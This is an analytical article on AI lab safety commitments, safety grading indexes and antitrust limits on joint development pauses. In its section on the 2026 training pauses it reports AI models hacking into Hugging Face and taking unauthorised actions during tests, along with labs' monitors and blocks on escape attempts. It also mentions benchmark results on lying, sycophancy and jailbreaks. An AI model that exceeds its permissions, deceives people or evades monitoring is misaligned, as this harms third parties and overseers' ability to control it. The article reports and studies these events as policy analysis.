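Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Tests had not produced the clear warnings it expected to take to governments, because models often passed the easy tests and newer models came out before the harder studies were finished. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation. And Anthropic thought later models would need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped government hackers.

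Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, adds that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A lab may report a danger more honestly if doing so disrupts its work less. The weakness of this argument is that the change also removes most of the immediate consequences of reporting the danger.

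Karnofsky also rejects the view that the race is a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs would gain from being careful together. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a lab that stops first gives up its position without making anyone else more willing to stop.

### Had Anthropic promised to stop?

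Critics objected as much to how Anthropic had presented its old policy as to the new policy itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. The commenter argued that a promise the company can change whenever it likes is not a commitment. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned.

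Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but says the policy had always warned that key commitments might change if other developers did not make similar ones. The documents support him only in part. The 2023 emergency exception concerned a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, not an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. From October 2024 the policy included a clear warning, but in a footnote. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

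Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate rules that reduced returns. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the companies for the conditions they now complain about. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

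Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. But Gallagher points out that shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. As a result, the law didn't cover Anthropic's more detailed promises, and the company could weaken them in February without violating it.

### Stretching the rules without changing them

A lab can also loosen its framework by interpreting it generously. Gallagher describes two cases:

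- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability "High". Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.
- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit was not meant for coding models. A later Grok model scored 49%.

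OpenAI's wording partly supports both sides. The framework mentions long-range independence when it describes the danger, but omits it from the safeguards the rating requires for large-scale use inside the company. Because the framework is voluntary, the lab that wants to release the model interprets the rule, rather than a court or regulator.

### The training pauses of 2026

In the same post, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Within about six months, two frontier companies had paused some of their training.

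OpenAI stopped for two weeks in August 2026 after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

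Both labs added controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

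These pauses show that a lab can stop temporarily without first getting its rivals to agree, even when a stock market listing is approaching. They are weaker evidence that a lab would keep the kind of promise Anthropic dropped, because both labs stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas the old policy required a pause before a dangerous model existed. Nolan's report connects the pauses to the incidents and to a petition by AI employees, and doesn't mention a threshold in either company's framework.

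The pauses were also short. For a lab that releases a major model every six months, a two-week pause in all training takes up about 8% of the cycle, and these labs paused only some of their training. Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

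### Do customers reward safer models?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has mostly improved safety. He says pressure to release new models gives labs a strong reason to build tools that make those models behave as intended. He cites results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, which showed less deception, flattery and other misbehaviour in 2025 as models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

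Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies often discover what is safe only by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, a lab that stops also gives up the knowledge it needs to make later models safe. Rinehart admits that the improvement may not continue as models become much more powerful.

The trend is evidence against the idea that competition always makes AI less safe, but it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart notes that xAI was "a different story altogether", although it faced the same competitors. Better testing tools, staff who care about safety and pressure from governments could all have contributed. Labs can also train models to do well on Petri, as they can on any benchmark. The break-in at Hugging Face came three months after Rinehart's article, so the earlier gains did not prevent serious misbehaviour.

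Whether customers reward safety depends on who suffers when it fails. A company whose coding assistant deletes its files bears the loss and can switch to another supplier, so the supplier earns more by fixing the fault. Flattery from an assistant is a harder case because some users enjoy it, but users can at least notice it and complain.

Customers have much less reason to pay for a safeguard when the risk falls on everyone. A safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion biological attack by one in 10,000 would be worth $100 million a year to the world, or just over one cent per person. If it sometimes blocked harmless biology questions and cost each of a million customers $5 a year, their total loss would be $5 million. The safeguard would be worth 20 times what it cost, but each customer would give up $5 for about a cent of protection and would be better off with a rival product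 without it.

Events in early 2026 fit this distinction. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost the Defense Department's business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days. Customers seemed to reward a public stand on an issue they understood. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause within about a week of this, which evidently did not put many of them off. Downloads are only a rough guide to what customers valued, because the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity.

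The rogue agents fall somewhere between these two kinds of harm. Hugging Face was a victim that could complain publicly, and any company connected to the internet could imagine being next. This gave OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to act, which they would not have had if nobody had yet experienced the danger. Published safety grades, such as the AI Safety Index, are meant to make less visible risks matter to customers and investors as well.

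### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's current policy still includes some promises to delay, but each applies only in a particular competitive situation. A "highly capable" model here means one that could, for example, compress into one year what would take two years at the average pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
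| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not require Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when it would be under the most pressure to cut corners. The second promise is also hard to trigger. If five rivals each have an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, and their choices are unrelated, the chance that all five do is 33%. Even if they all did, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them, including how they protect their weights and what they do with unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation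 it is in.

OpenAI's rule differs because it sets a minimum. If a rival's safeguards rate 4 out of 10, OpenAI may lower its own to just above 4. Two labs that follow this rule can't keep undercutting each other, since neither may fall below the other. But the least careful lab still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards, and that lab may have made no safety commitments.

Anthropic's third promise is the most likely to survive competition, because a lab can adopt a safeguard that takes little time or money without falling behind. Labs have already copied classifiers, thresholds and reports from each other under roughly those conditions. Anthropic gave up the commitment that could have delayed it by months or years. A pledge to match rivals could also cover measures that cause such delays, but only if every lab accepted the same condition and someone other than the labs checked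 whether they had met it.

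## Public safety grades: the AI Safety Index and AILuminate

Most customers lack the time and expertise to compare labs' safety frameworks. Organisations that publish safety grades hope to make it easy to tell careful labs from careless ones, so that a lab with a poor grade loses customers, staff or political support. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their policies and conduct, while AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades their models' answers.

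### Yardstick competition

Economists have studied a similar problem with monopolies. A regulated monopoly has little reason to cut costs if the regulator simply pays it whatever it spends. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each firm according to the costs of similar firms instead. If there are N firms, each receives the average cost of the others:

price for firm i = sum of the other firms' unit costs / (N − 1)

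Suppose three hospitals each treat 1,000 patients a year at a cost of $5,000 per patient. One of them could spend $200,000 on better scheduling and cut its cost to $4,700 per patient, saving $300,000. If the insurer pays each hospital its own costs, the payment falls by $300,000 and the hospital is $200,000 worse off. If the insurer pays the average cost of the other two, the payment stays at $5,000 per patient and the hospital gains $100,000. If two hospitals made this improvement and the third did nothing, the third would receive $4,700 per patient for treatment that cost it $5,000.

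In Shleifer's model, every firm ends up making the improvements that are worth their cost. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, was already paying hospitals in a similar way, with rates based on the patient's diagnosis.

A safety grade can work like this only if something a lab cares about depends on it. If a safeguard costs $10 million and the better grade brings in $2 million of business, the lab has no commercial reason to add it. The grade must also measure the effects of safety work, or labs will find other ways to raise it. Comparison also does little good if everyone gets worse together. If all three hospitals let their costs rise to $6,000, the payment rises to $6,000 and none of them loses money.

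### How reviewers grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas:

| Area | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable danger thresholds | B- |
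| Existential safety | 4 | A plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to models | B+ |

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They used an absolute scale, so in principle every company could get an A. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

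The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on) and averaged the reviewers' grades in each area. It then averaged the six areas, so information sharing counts as much as existential safety.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
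| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in scoring can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though the institute still lists it as a C+ in one passage. If five reviewers graded each area, two of them could have raised OpenAI to a C+ by each increasing its grade one step in a single area.

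Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received a lower grade, one received a higher grade and three kept the same grade. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and nearly the same panel, which makes the comparison more useful. But it added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and on military use, so some grades may have fallen because reviewers considered more kinds of harm, even if the company had not become less careful.

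### Have the grades changed what labs do?

No lab appears to have said it changed a practice because of the index. The main claim of influence comes from the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He also noted that more than half of the companies had answered it, after little interest at first.

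This is weak evidence, because Tegmark has an interest in the index seeming influential and Axios reports no example of a changed practice. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can earn credit just by responding. And while participation has grown, xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition.

Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grade. It climbed from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and those deadlines could explain Meta's progress just as well.

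Anthropic's grade suggests that weakening a promise does little harm to a company's standing when its rivals do the same. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause between the two editions, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The company still got a B-, the highest grade for safety frameworks, and kept first place overall. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges.

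The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate index that scores how much AI developers disclose, offers a longer record. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The early rise fits the idea that companies respond to public grades, but any such effect did not last. The averages also depend on which companies the index covers, since scores vary widely. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

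### Objections to the index

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company could reject that policy and still run careful tests. If all ten information-sharing indicators had equal weight, this one could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points, which is small but more than three times the gap between OpenAI's score and a C+.

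Axios also notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Their opinions on unsettled research questions may affect the grades. One reviewer thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another said much the same about alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Many safety researchers would disagree. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

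Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once users have their own copy. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and the institute found neither at Mistral.

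A more basic problem is that reviewers see mostly what companies choose to publish. The nuclear industry's confidential grades come from inspectors who spend weeks inside a plant, whereas the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or judge how well they protect their model weights. A careful but secretive lab will therefore get a worse grade than it deserves, and a lab can improve its grade by writing more about what it already does. Openness still has some value, because outsiders can hold a company to what it has published.

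### How AILuminate tests a model

AILuminate avoids much of this dependence on company documents by testing the models directly. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind it, grew out of a group that measured how fast computers run AI software. A working group of researchers and engineers from companies and universities developed the first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025).

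The test covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, suicide, privacy, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. Three suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts in the voices of malicious or vulnerable users. Some are direct requests for harmful help, while others use a simple trick, such as a claim that the user is a safety researcher. MLCommons lets developers practise on half the prompts and keeps the other 12,000 hidden for the official test.

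AILuminate uses several AI models to judge each answer, because a single judge might rate models from its own developer too highly. MLCommons trained some of these judges on answers that people had labelled, with three people voting on each one. It keeps secret which judges it uses and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise, a company could build the same judges into its product, block every answer they rated unsafe and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe.

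The score, S, is the percentage of answers that break the rules. For most grades, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference:

relative score = S of the tested model / S of the reference

MLCommons takes the two safest publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The last column below assumes a reference where 2% of answers break the rules.

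| Grade | Requirement | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 6% or more |

The standard rises as small models improve. In this example, a model that breaks the rules in 0.9% of its answers would get Very Good, but it would get only Good if the reference rate fell to 1%. This resembles Shleifer's scheme, except that a frontier lab has to stay ahead of small free models rather than its strongest rivals.

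The judges are the largest known source of error. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less for the grades because the same judges score the reference models, but the errors do not cancel completely. Suppose a model actually breaks the rules in 0.8% of its answers and the reference in 2%, a ratio of 0.4. If the judges also flag 1% of harmless answers, the measured scores become about 1.8% and 3%. The ratio rises to 0.6, and the model gets Good instead of Very Good. False alarms at that rate would also keep a perfectly safe model from getting Excellent.

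Developers could also record the hidden prompts, because MLCommons has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. MLCommons keeps spare prompts to rotate into the test, and it can permanently ban a model from the benchmark if the developer tunes the model to the test or advertises its grade after changing the model.

### Do frontier labs compete on the result?

MLCommons did not wait for frontier labs to volunteer. It tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because it judged that the public was most interested in them, and it let companies that had sponsored the work opt in. Employees of Google and Meta helped develop the benchmark. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives these results, which are for models from 2024:

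| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku: Very Good |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good | Gemma 2 9B: Very Good |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: Good | Llama 3.1 8B: Good |
| Microsoft | Phi 3.5 MoE: Very Good | Phi 3.5 Mini: Good |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: Good | GPT-4o mini: Good |
| Mistral | Mistral Large: Fair | Ministral 8B: Fair |
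| Mistral, with a filter on answers | Mistral Large: Good | Ministral 8B: Good |

The grades reflect safety measures, since adding a filter raised both Mistral models from Fair to Good. But they barely separate the leading labs, which all got Good or Very Good, and a customer choosing between late-2026 models learns almost nothing from the grades.

Frontier labs show little sign of competing on AILuminate or any other shared safety test. Stanford HAI looked at which results developers had reported for seven leading models. Nearly all reported scores on the main capability benchmarks, but most of the results for nine safety and responsibility benchmarks were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of them. Labs run their own safety tests, but customers cannot use those to compare labs.

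### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Even if labs did compete on safety scores, they might raise their scores simply by building more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. The title means presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They calculated the score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best captures how the models differ. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

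Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on general ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

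The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
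| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability more closely than many tests designed to measure it.

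The exact measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy. In its simplest form, where lower is better, it is 0.24 for the first model (0.6 × 0.4) and about 0.05 for the second.

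A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, because users benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But a lab that advertises the higher score as evidence of its safety work may only have trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for citing one version of a bias test as a safety result, although that version had a correlation of 0.77 with general ability. A low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than ability, so the test may still measure safety poorly.

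### What later results add

Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on recent models, so the exact correlations may be out of date. In 2024 more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, but this may have changed. Rinehart cites results from Anthropic's Petri tool that showed flattery falling in 2025 as models improved. Petri uses a different test, so the two findings are not directly comparable.

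AILuminate's grades seem to reflect more than a model's ability. Llama 3.1 405B is about 50 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, yet both were graded Good, and Google's small Gemma model did better than its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models from the same developer usually got the same grade, as one would expect if the developer's choices about safety mattered more than size. But the grades are broad and could hide a moderate effect of ability.

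Scores on other safety tests are nearing the maximum. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, one of the benchmarks the AI Safety Index uses to grade labs on current harms. Differences that small give reviewers little basis for ranking labs.

Harder attacks still expose weaknesses. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to a model's replies and raised the attack success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons later built a separate jailbreak benchmark, and nearly every model in its trial version did worse under attack than in normal use. Ren and colleagues found that greater ability did not help models resist jailbreaks, so a public ranking on such a test would give labs a stronger reason to do real safety work. But MLCommons identified the models in the trial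 only by number, so the scores did not affect any lab's reputation.

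## The 2026 proposal to slow down together, and antitrust law

Public safety grades can reward a lab for being more careful than its rivals, but they don't help several labs slow down at once. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all publicly supported slowing down together. Such a plan may be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that restrain competition. A joint delay resembles a cartel's decision to produce less.

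### From the June essay to the September replies

In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, which would begin when an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarizes the essay's argument. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but it worried that small faults in today's models could multiply as models built their successors. It wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or a temporary pause, and it expected to join one if other developers near the frontier did too, in a way everyone could verify.

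For a joint pause, well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone. Its reason was similar to the one in the June essay, which was that a lab that stopped by itself "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what should happen next.

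A petition by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They included senior staff at several leading labs, but their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

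On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of his own, and three rivals replied the same day.

| Who | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June | Expects to slow down or pause if other leading labs verifiably do the same |
| Employees of several labs | July | The government should support a global slowdown of automated AI development |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September | Labs should cooperate on slowing down to improve safety, and the government should mediate or at least permit the talks |
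| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12 September | Welcomes consistent federal safety requirements, but labs need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | 12 September | Agreed publicly with Amodei's proposals |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 12 September | Agreed publicly with Amodei's proposals |

Huamani mentions no start date, length or limit for the slowdown, and no specific commitment from Musk or Hassabis. Their agreement may have meant only that they liked the general idea. OpenAI did not suggest a way to measure a limit until the end of November, when it proposed using a statistic called perplexity.

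Amodei and Altman also disagreed about the law. Amodei thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman thought the labs could start without one. Both could be right if Altman meant work that each lab does by itself and Amodei meant talks about a common pace, since antitrust law treats the two differently.

### Agreements that courts condemn and agreements that they weigh

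Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, comparing the harm an agreement does to competition with its benefits. For example, two chipmakers that share the cost of testing a machine may be able to sell better chips for less.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made such an agreement, and the court won't consider their reasons for it.

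Limits on output are on that list because they raise prices. Suppose two companies supply all the cement in a region, and each sells 100 tonnes a week at $100 a tonne. They agree to sell 80 tonnes each, and the shortage raises the price to $140. Each company's weekly income rises from $10,000 to $11,200, while builders pay more and get less cement.

A joint delay can have a similar effect. Suppose two labs with 10 million subscribers between them have each finished a better model, which would be worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. While the labs compete, each risks losing subscribers to the other if it holds its model back. If they agree to wait three months, subscribers lose $150 million of value and can't switch to a better model. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so the labs could owe $450 million.

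Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts "ordinarily" condemn output limits as illegal per se. That 1984 case concerned limits on how many football games colleges could sell to television. The Court made an exception and weighed the limits' effects, because college teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI labs would find it harder to argue that their product depends on cooperation, since they already build and sell models separately.

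Even if a court did weigh the effects, it might not count safety as a benefit. Suppose the three-month delay also reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. That reduction is worth $1 billion on average, more than six times what subscribers lose. But most of this benefit goes to people who are not the labs' customers, and it comes from having less competition.

The Supreme Court rejected an argument of this kind in 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a carefully monitored AI pause, since the danger is much larger and falls on outsiders.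 A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of lawsuits, including some from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

### Why a pause that works is legally riskier

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop developing similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met an agreed safety threshold. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions:

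| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each lab | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| Formal agreement | The labs, which promise each other to pause | High, because a court could treat it as an output limit |

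The legally safest version of a slowdown is also the weakest in practice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

A formal agreement would deal with that by including notice, inspections and penalties for cheating. But those signed terms would also be strong evidence for anyone trying to prove that the competitors had agreed to restrict output.

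Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by requiring every frontier developer to stop when its model passes a defined danger threshold. Companies obeying such a law wouldn't be conspiring with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but saw no sign in June that Congress was about to adopt it.

### The withdrawn guidelines and the cybersecurity precedent

In late 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official advice about joint projects. The guidelines dated from 2000 and did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies would judge a collaboration. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Just Security pointed out in August that the agencies had still issued nothing about AI security.

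The remaining options suit slow, formal projects. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for its opinion of a plan, but the answer often takes months. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government face smaller damages if somebody sues. Neither option helps much when a researcher finds a dangerous flaw and wants to tell a rival company about it the same day.

Cybersecurity companies once had the same worry. In 2014 the two agencies found that lawyers were advising some firms not to share information about attacks with competitors. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". But companies could still face private lawsuits and claims under state law, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. It protects private organisations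 that exchange information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them.

Just Security's contributors think the 2015 law may not have legalised much that was previously illegal, but made companies far more certain about what they could legally do. The law is a good precedent for letting AI labs exchange warnings. It is a weaker precedent for a joint delay, which could reduce what labs sell to their customers, whereas telling a competitor about a hacker does not.

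### What the Schiff and Banks bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would create a safe harbour (a legal rule that protects defined conduct from liability) for labs that work together on six kinds of risk. The examples in the table are invented.

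| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese lab copies an American model through thousands of false accounts |
| AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A model guides a novice through making a virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure | A model's actions shut down part of a power grid |
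| People become much less able to monitor, control or switch off an AI system | A model disables the software that monitors it |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above | A model trains a successor that its developer can't contain |
| Somebody gains unauthorised access, creating one of the risks above or benefiting one of the four countries | Hackers copy a model's weights |

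The bill protects companies that exchange information or help each other with one of these risks. It also protects agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Before a delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for approval. The department must keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

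The protection applies only if the companies' "exclusive purpose" is to reduce the risk, which the bill defines to allow other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If somebody sues, the companies have the burden of proving that they more likely than not met these conditions.

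The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop the companies. It would succeed against an agreement that violates antitrust law if the companies couldn't prove that they were acting in good faith and only for safety. It would also succeed if it showed that their plan was likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause that let a hostile government's labs catch up might fail that test, even if every company had good intentions.

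Under the bill, companies that share information cannot use its protection to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange price and cost information. The bill does not repeat these prohibitions for joint delays. A joint delay must have safety as its only purpose, which should rule out most of the same abuses, but a court would have to examine the companies' motives to find them.

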